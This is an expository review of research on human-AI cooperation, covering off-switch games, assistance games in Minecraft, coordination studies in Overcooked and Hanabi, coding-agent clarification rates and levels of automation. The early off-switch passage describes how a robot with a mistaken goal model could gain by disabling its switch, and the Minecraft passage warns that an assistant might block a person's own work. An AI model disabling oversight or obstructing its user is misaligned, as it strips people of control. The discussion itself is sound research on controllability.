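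Part of the trouble is the original model's simple mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers the model's normal distribution of beliefs and its formula for human error typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of irrationality. It also proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, though a robot that has these wrong will still choose wrongly.

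The robot may also be wrong about which goals are possible. Evidence can shift its belief only among the goals its designers included. Suppose the controller of a bottle factory considers only two goals, making more bottles and making cheaper ones. The owner keeps stopping the line because nobody is buying, and the controller takes this as evidence that he wants cheaper bottles. It can become nearly certain of a goal he does not have, and then it has little incentive to let him stop it.

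Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of a wrong model to later work. They also noted that pressing the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could learn about the goal in other ways, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. As a remedy, they suggested looking for strategies that work across a range of human behaviour. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) tries to improve the model by basing it on cognitive science. Either approach could make errors rarer, but neither guarantees that the true goal is among those the robot considers.

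A second objection is that the person may not know enough to judge the action. In the off-switch game she knows its value, U, but a user who must approve a deletion may see only a command and a branch name. If she cannot tell a useful deletion from a harmful one, her answer is unrelated to U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this case for a switch that goes off at random. Waiting is then worth the average value of the action multiplied by the chance that it goes ahead, which never exceeds the value of the better option, acting or switching off. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting for a supervisor who means well but cannot tell useful actions from harmful ones.

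By the same calculation, waiting for her answer becomes worthwhile if the agent also shows her who last worked on the branch and whether it holds work that exists nowhere else. Her answer then depends again on what the deletion would do. Sometimes she knows something the agent doesn't, such as a colleague's plan to use the branch tomorrow. Without that fact, even an agent that knew exactly what she valued could do something she knows to be disastrous.

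I take these objections to limit the theorem rather than refute it.

A switch that the machine cannot disable also works regardless of what the machine calculates, but the person must still find out in time that she needs to press it.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each correct placement or removal adds one point to the shared reward, and each incorrect one subtracts a point. Placing a block is therefore worthwhile, leaving aside later consequences, when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

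A standard learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a system that learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next actions, then plans with those predictions. They also tried rewarding the standard assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by keeping the person from placing blocks it could place itself.

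The training required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues could test the objection about wrong models by comparing eight simulations. The two that assumed near-optimal behaviour finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these two did worst when paired with the other simulations. The best assistants were trained with simulations that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, and the recordings covered only 18 sessions by five people. A useful model of the person may therefore not need much data, at least for a task as narrow as this one.

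In the final study, 16 participants each built a house alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. When the new assistant had built a wall too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant could infer the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

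These results support the idea that a machine can learn a goal from a person's corrections. They are weaker evidence about when it should ask, because the assistant could not ask questions and a misplaced block is easy to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that language models trained the same way would ask clarifying questions, but did not test this.

### How often a coding agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but the agent's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to a summary reposted by CFA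 UK, an investment professionals' body.

Horvitz's thresholds predict this increase if harder tasks leave the agent less sure of what the user wants. But we can't tell from the question rate whether the agent asked at the right moments. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop in the wrong places, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

The agent also stopped for a mix of reasons. In 35 per cent of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11 per cent it sought approval before acting. In another 12 per cent it asked for missing passwords or access, and may have been unable to continue without them. Claude sorted these cases itself, and Anthropic could not inspect the conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

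Users' reasons for interrupting the agent give some idea of the questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably telling the agent something it could have asked about earlier, but in other cases neither side could have known the information was missing until the work had begun.

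## How person and machine predict each other

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor both want to get past. If one steps to her left and the other to his right, they bump into each other. Keeping left or keeping right would have worked if both had expected it. The choice of side is a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting together, which works only if both parties choose the same one. A person and a machine can fail in the same way, even when the machine has exactly the right goal. In an assistance game they share a reward, but neither can tell from it which side the other will take.

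### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues at Facebook, 2020) reduces the problem to a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1.0, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9.

Many game-playing machines learn by self-play, in which a program plays with copies of itself and keeps whatever raises the score. In the lever game, such a program settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 every time with its copy. A second program, trained separately in the same way, is equally likely to settle on any of the nine, so the two match one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, since the other nine all give the same score. But self-play never leads a program to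 the tenth lever, because it gives a lower score with a copy.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, changes what the program maximises. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the game's symmetries φ, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the fourth lever with the seventh. Always pulling the fourth lever now scores only 1/9, because the relabellings move the partner's choice to each of the nine levers equally often. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so pulling it scores 0.9.

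The tenth lever is also the better choice with a person if she is likely enough to pull it. Suppose she pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. The tenth lever then yields 0.9q on average and any other yields (1 − q)/9, so the tenth is better if q is above about 11 per cent. Someone choosing blindly would pull it 10 per cent of the time, so even a slight preference for the odd lever out is enough. But real levers also have positions and colours, which other-play ignores by design, and a person might pull the one on the far left because it comes first.

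### Cooking with a stranger

Designers can also train a machine on records of what people do. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tried this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players make soup from three onions, put it in a dish and serve it. For each of five kitchens, the researchers used about 16 recorded games between two people to train a simple program to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to score well alongside an imitator. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a varied population of agents.

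Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitator outscored both others in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

Carroll and colleagues also report informal observations of how the other agents failed. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. When the person decided to fill the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for her to deliver the soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with the person until she gave way.

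People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the gap between the agents was smaller than in simulation. A team's score can therefore hide poor coordination if the person does all the adapting.

Self-play has produced machines that beat the best human players at Go, but it is weaker at cooperation. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small games. In the competitive game, a plan made for a perfect opponent should earn the machine 3 points, and it earns 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a plan made for a perfect partner should earn 8 points but earns only 1 when the partner does something else.

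An agent can also prepare for strangers by training with partners who follow many different conventions. In a test with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way beat people's average score with an expert human partner. But training with varied partners is not enough if the person has a different goal from theirs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a range of partners who all pursued the highest score kept adding onions to her tomatoes, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

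### Hanabi: the score and the player's opinion

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play cards of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend one of a few hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Since hints are scarce, players often rely on conventions that give a hint meaning beyond its literal content.

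Hu and colleagues found that self-play agents averaged 24.0 points when paired with themselves but only 2.5 when paired with agents trained separately by the same method. In one pair, the first agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the second took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play, a training method that in this case shuffled the colours, raised the average between separately trained agents to 15.3. Adding a second training task, predicting which cards were playable, raised it to 22.1.

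They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 21.0 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so that score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

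A higher score did not make people like the other-play agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with it and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The players did not know which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though with so few players the study could have missed a modest difference. But the players preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it the better player. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored a total of 57 points with the other-play agent and 28 with SmartBot.

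Experienced players disliked the other-play agent most, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder. After the agent ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some players found the agent undemanding only because they had stopped trying to cooperate with it. Outside a game, people who gave up on a machine in this way might stop using it or stop checking what it did, however well it performed on average.

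*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment by the same group, with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated them for teamwork. The ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the team's score, which fell to 0.20 after excluding an agent that played at random. SmartBot and the other-play agent got similar ratings this time, so the clear preference found in 2021 may not hold for other groups of players.

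Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from what the cards and hints literally show instead of from private conventions. People can therefore like a learned partner at least as much as a hand-written one. Players seemed to lose a lot of goodwill toward an agent that made obvious blunders. They could click a button to mark a questionable move, and 43 per cent of the clicks after an agent played a card were for a card that could be identified as unplayable from information the agent already had.

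### Language models and the "natural" signal

A language model has learned from human text, so we might expect it to know the conventions people use. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with pairs of models playing nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, but the two have never agreed on what the light means. She can also spend 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or give up and receive 1 point. Bob earns the pair 10 points if he guesses correctly and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or he can give up and receive 0.5.

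Without a convention for what the light means, Bob can't learn anything from it. A guess would be right half the time and average zero, so he should give up. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, which is the best that strangers can do. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that either meaning of the light was arbitrary, then used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean the dog, called this the natural convention, and guessed wrong.

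Models did not coordinate reliably even with copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time in the ordinary game, but only about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Instead it switched the light on for both animals, which gives Bob no information. More capable models were not always better. Two small models found the best strategy, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving every model the same short statement of general coordination principles led them to consistently choose the safe 5 points.

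Hayler and colleagues paired models with models, so their scores do not measure how well people and models coordinate. A person can usually ask what a signal means, or explain her own, but only if she realises that it is unclear. A user who answers a coding agent's plan with "looks good" may mean only that the plan is sound. If the agent treats this as the signal to start, the misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the agent has changed the files.

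### When an update breaks expectations

People who use a machine for long enough learn where it makes mistakes, but a new version can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. It is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year she learns to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. She has no reason to start checking those predictions, so some of these patients may get the wrong care.

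To test the effect, the researchers had online workers judge whether objects were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the right answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as being wrong about every blue square. Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers received a version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time.

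Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares and Marvin is wrong about exactly those. A worker who has learned this accepts the other 80 recommendations and earns $3.20. The new version is wrong about only 15 objects, but they are all red circles, where she has learned to trust Marvin. If she carries on as before, she accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. If the 15 errors were all among the blue squares, she would still earn $3.20, and could earn $3.40 once she learned which recommendations about blue squares to trust.

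The experiment showed the same pattern. Teams did worse after an update that introduced new errors than with no update, even though the program had become more accurate, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. An update that only removed errors improved the teams' results.

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the red-circle example, compatibility is 81 per cent (65 out of 80), yet the worker still loses nearly all her earnings. When they retrained ordinary prediction models on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, compatibility ranged from 40 to 76 per cent. The old models had 200 training examples and the new ones had 5,000, so smaller updates might be less disruptive.

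Their remedy adds a training penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. Developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a considerably larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits the penalty to each user's past experience. The benefit varied widely between users.

### Ten challenges

Conventions, habits and updates all affect whether each party can predict the other. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need when they work together. They must agree to cooperate, which the article calls a Basic Compact. They must also be able to predict one another, be open to direction from one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. From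 these requirements the article derives ten challenges for a machine:

1. Keep to the agreement to work together, and give notice when it can't.
2. Model what the other participants intend and how their work is going.
3. Be predictable, and predict the others reasonably well.
4. Accept direction.
5. Make its status and intentions obvious.
6. Interpret the signals that others give.
7. Negotiate goals when the situation changes.
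8. Treat plans as joint and open to revision.
9. Help direct attention to what matters.
10. Help keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

People have to work to establish common ground even when they have good equipment. At an army exercise the researchers observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The commander and one of his staff both saw it, but the commander could not tell whether the other man had, so he called him to make sure.

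Directability means that people can change what the machine does as conditions and priorities change. Klein and colleagues suggest explicit policies that limit a machine's behaviour and that people can alter without rewriting its code. Such limits also help users predict the machine, since a user who has barred a coding agent from the shared server knows that it should not act there. The tenth challenge limits all the others, because every signal and check takes time. Horvitz also assumes this about questions in his calculation.

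Adapting to an operator can make a system harder to predict. Klein and colleagues warn that the more a system adapts to its operator, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to it, since its behaviour keeps changing. In Overcooked, however, the agent that adapted to people did better than the ones that did not. Both can be true if the person can see why the behaviour changes. A cook who sees her partner take the free route round the kitchen can easily predict the next move, but pilots might be surprised by an autopilot that changed its responses to suit each of them.

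*Ten Challenges* states principles but reports no experiments testing them. The game studies support its emphasis on prediction, and the study of updates shows that predictability can matter more than a gain in accuracy. None of these studies tests whether a machine that met all ten challenges would prevent accidents.

### Teammate or tool

Some researchers want machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, discusses designs meant to achieve this and focuses on how person and machine depend on each other. The objection is that a machine, however complicated, is still a tool. It does not make promises or give up its own goals for the team, and it cannot answer for its part if a patient or passenger comes to harm.

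Klein and colleagues concede much of this. In 2004 they wrote that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the agreements that people make with one another. At best, they thought, machines might eventually be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, with a literal understanding of language and little sense of nuance. They also cite an argument by Charles Billings and their co-author David Woods that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate. Language models have since become much better at interpreting ordinary speech, but interpreting a request correctly still does not make a model responsible for the result.

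The word can also lead people to predict badly. We often predict what coworkers will do by imagining ourselves in their place, but Klein and colleagues warn that this does not usually work with machines. The Hanabi player who complained that "he" threw information away judged the agent as if it were a person ignoring him, but the agent may have been using hints differently.

Calling the machine a tool also has a drawback, because the user of an autopilot or a coding agent has to wonder what it will do next, unlike the user of a hammer. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, instead treat people, machines, displays and procedures as one system, in which some machines behave like agents. A designer can then ask whether the pilot can predict the autopilot without deciding whether it is a tool or a colleague.

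The objection is therefore right about responsibility and agreement, but cooperation still requires predictability, directability and shared information. Researchers can also study the label "teammate" separately from the quality of the cooperation. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops one scale for how cooperative a machine seems and another for whether people perceive it as a teammate, using data from 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with both human and artificial partners. A driver could rate her car as cooperative but not as a teammate, and still know when it will brake.

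## Dividing the work between person and machine

A driver can predict her car more easily if she knows which parts of the driving it will do. Somebody has to decide that in advance, and the oldest method is to give each task to whichever party does it better. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* notes that the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up a list for this purpose in 1951. On his list, people had the advantage in recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines in speed, force, repetition and calculation.

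Such a list goes out of date, since software now recognises many patterns better than people do. It is also too general for a designer, who needs to know how well a particular crew and control system will do a particular task. Fitts and his colleagues called for research to supply these data. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, quote a 1985 assessment that the data did not exist and probably never would. They think this is still true.

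### Levels and stages

In 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale in place of an either-or choice. A level of automation is how much of a task, from gathering information to carrying out the action, the machine does without the person. In the simplified form that most writers quote, there are ten:

1. The machine gives no help.
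2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting.
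10. It decides and acts without any reference to the person.

AI agents often work at level 5, using a permission prompt to ask the user to approve a single action before it runs. This puts a human in the loop. At level 6 the human is on the loop, and from level 7 up, she may learn of an action only after it happens.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation. They did this because a single number poorly describes a machine that does nearly all of one part of a job and very little of another. A designer using their model first considers how a proposed division of work would affect the operator's workload, awareness, checking and skill, and then considers the machine's reliability and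 the harm that a wrong action could do.

The coding agent that cleans up old branches shows how the scheme works. Suppose it needs approval before it deletes anything:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the user does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Lists the branches and reads their history | Nothing, unless she looks for herself | High |
| Analysing it | Works out which branches are old | Nothing, unless she checks the reasoning | High |
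| Deciding | Proposes a command that deletes them | Approves or refuses | Medium (level 5) |
| Acting | Runs the command | Reads the result | High |

If the user turns the permission prompts off, only the third row changes. When they are on, her approval depends on what the agent did in the first two rows. If it overlooked a colleague's unfinished work, the list she sees gives her no reason to refuse. This agent has a human in the loop at only one of the four stages.

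The classification also takes some judgement. When the agent treats any branch untouched for six months as old, it is arguably making a decision, although the table lists this under analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe meeting the same difficulty on a larger scale when they reanalysed a 1998 experiment in a nuclear plant simulator. Plant experts had rated six scenarios by their level of automation. They tried to confirm these ratings by counting and timing the work of the plant's automatic devices and the operators' manual actions, but almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on which reasonable formula they used.

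Several airlines also started with rigidly defined levels of automation and later dropped them, according to a 2013 report on flight decks that Jamieson and Skraaning cite. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off in many combinations, which don't fall into a single order from less to more automation. The airlines revised their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation.

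### The work that remains

Automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can require new coordination from the operator. Both the list and the levels make it easy to think instead of a job as separate tasks, some of which can be handed to a machine without changing the rest. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned against this view. *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, a 2002 article by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, makes the same argument against lists like Fitts's (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at").

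*Impacts of machine learning on work* points out that when a computer system diagnoses faults, somebody still has to notice the problem, collect the information the system needs, explain the diagnosis to the user and carry out the repair. Some of this work is new, and the rest has to fit the system's inputs and outputs. Olson notes that automation let airlines do without navigators and flight engineers. The remaining pilots now also had to instruct and supervise the systems that had replaced their colleagues.

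Something similar may be happening in software. The Straits Times says Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The senior engineers' own tasks are formally unchanged, but they have more code to read and presumably less time to write any. The same article cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, where a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and worse decisions.

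The objection implies that designers cannot judge a division of labour by testing the person and the machine separately, because neither test includes the work that the division creates. It does not imply that designers should avoid dividing jobs.

### More automation and its failures

Researchers have run experiments on whole arrangements of people and machines for several decades. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 of these experiments in a meta-analysis, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or took over a later stage. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation and by results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they match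 and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload, as rated by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation helped as long as it worked. It also tended to reduce workload, although that result was borderline and two studies found a strong increase. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

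The drawbacks increased most where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, so the second figure is not decisive. Onnasch and her colleagues still offer a plausible explanation. People who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of the situation, while people who only watch can lose track of it because the machine is handling it. The researchers recommend that operators keep some part in deciding and acting wherever taking over badly from the machine would have serious consequences.

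An experiment with pilots gives this advice some support. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared fully manual control with two kinds of automation. In one, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept the final decision to release a weapon. In the other, the computer did everything. Pilots made larger tracking errors under manual control than with either kind of automation, but they responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision than when the computer did everything.

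### Licensed crews in a plant simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included participants other than students. They argued that its results might hold for laboratory tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of power stations had little reason to rely on those results.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in simulators that reproduce an entire control room. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, although the lumberjack effect predicted that it would fall. Neither workload nor performance after a failure changed measurably.

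Jamieson and Skraaning describe two other studies. In one, automating the procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, awareness or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and did not have to use the automated system. In the other, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and crews stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of events, narrowed these to 17 probable cases and had experts review them. They did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

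In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the experiment with licensed crews. Their most important objection is that the experiment did not test a failure of the automation. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computer system that helped operators follow procedures, kept working. A crew with a stuck valve still has the system's help, whereas a pilot whose autopilot has dropped out has lost that help. More automation could therefore make the crew's task easier and the pilot's harder.

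They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. With eight crews in each condition, it could have missed a real difference. The test of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Operators also reported more difficulty with being out of the loop as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings less weight because measured performance had not declined.

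In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion that the effect lacks support in complex work. Neither side has shown what happens when a highly automated support system fails while an experienced crew is using it. Until someone tests that, the meta-analysis gives designers a reason to prepare for failures, but they cannot use it to predict how much worse a professional will perform at one degree of automation than at another. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), Vasta and Biondi describe mixed findings for driving too. Some studies reported unsuitable levels of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

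### Person and machine together, or the better of the two

Most of these experiments compare one degree of automation with another, but a designer may also want to know whether to combine the person and the machine at all. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

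The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). So on the measures the researchers chose, leaving the task entirely to the better of the two would, on average, have worked better than combining them.

The result depended heavily on whether people or AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same interface and the same AI accuracy, people classified bird images correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent.

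A person with the final word can make a more accurate machine's results worse. Of 100 hotel reviews, the AI judges 73 correctly and 27 wrongly. If the person overrules a share *a* of its wrong verdicts and a share *b* of its right ones, the pair gets 73 + 27*a* − 73*b* correct. The pair therefore beats the AI alone only if the person is more than 73/27, or about 2.7, times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. She can meet this condition without being better than the AI at judging reviews. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, she would have to be more than 19 times as likely. As machines improve, the person has to be much more selective about overruling them to add anything.

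People made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. Usually the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two answers, so they duplicated the work instead of dividing it. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so little data it could easily be due to chance.

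The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combining people and AI led to losses (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19). That gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail.

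Two later papers qualify the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments often give people no chance to learn how to work with the AI. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example needed a year to learn when to trust her software, but a participant in a short experiment may never find out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

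Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first one. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. Results were better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the argument for dividing the work, but the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons between groups of studies exploratory.

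AI agents did this newer review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three steps and had a second AI model check more, but they acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. The agreement with the 2024 review is reassuring because people did that review by hand.

Combining a person's judgment with a model's achieves little if the two tend to make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how their errors must be related for the pair to beat both, and finds that the conditions can be strict. For example, if a forecaster and a model are both unbiased but her typical error is twice as large, a plain average of their forecasts beats the model only if their errors have a correlation below −0.25, so that she tends to guess too high when it guesses too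 low. With the best possible weighting, any correlation below 0.5 is enough. The paper found that current models did not naturally meet its conditions on real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had limited effect.

### High automation with high human control

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, more automation always means less human control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2020 that this limits what designers can imagine. He proposed treating automation and control as separate dimensions, so that a system can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, previews the picture and can delete it afterwards. An airbag is just as automatic, but the driver has no control over it when it inflates.

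Any single action still involves a trade-off between human control and automation, since a machine either waits for approval or goes ahead without it. Shneiderman's claim that a system can have high levels of both is more convincing for a whole task. The user of a coding agent could block its access to the shared server, see a list of what it is about to delete, and restore any branch it removes. The agent could then do nearly all of the work without asking her to approve each step, and she would still control the result.

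*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* comes close to testing part of this idea. It reports three simulator studies in which licensed nuclear crews were shown what the plant's automatic devices were doing. This appeared to improve the crews' performance in the first two studies, but better information is only one of the things a person needs for control.

A direct test would vary the two dimensions separately. Some users would work with an agent that completes whole tasks by itself, and others with the same agent plus the means to set limits, preview changes and undo them. The second group should get results closer to what they wanted, especially on tasks where the researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong, without doing much more of the work themselves. Feeling more in control would not be enough. The researchers would also have to run the agent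 alone, which most experiments in the 2026 review did not do, to find out whether the users' control improved the outcome. If users did better only by approving every step, the result would favour Sheridan and Verplank's single scale.

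## What the machine shows the person

A user can block, preview or undo an agent's actions only if she can tell what it is doing. That can be hard even with a simple machine, because the same button may do different things depending on the machine's mode, the state that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe a remote control that works a television, a video recorder, a stereo and a cable box. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. When the phone rings she presses "mute", but nothing happens, because the remote is still in video recorder mode and she should have pressed "TV" first. The buttons look the same in every mode, so she has to remember which device she last selected.

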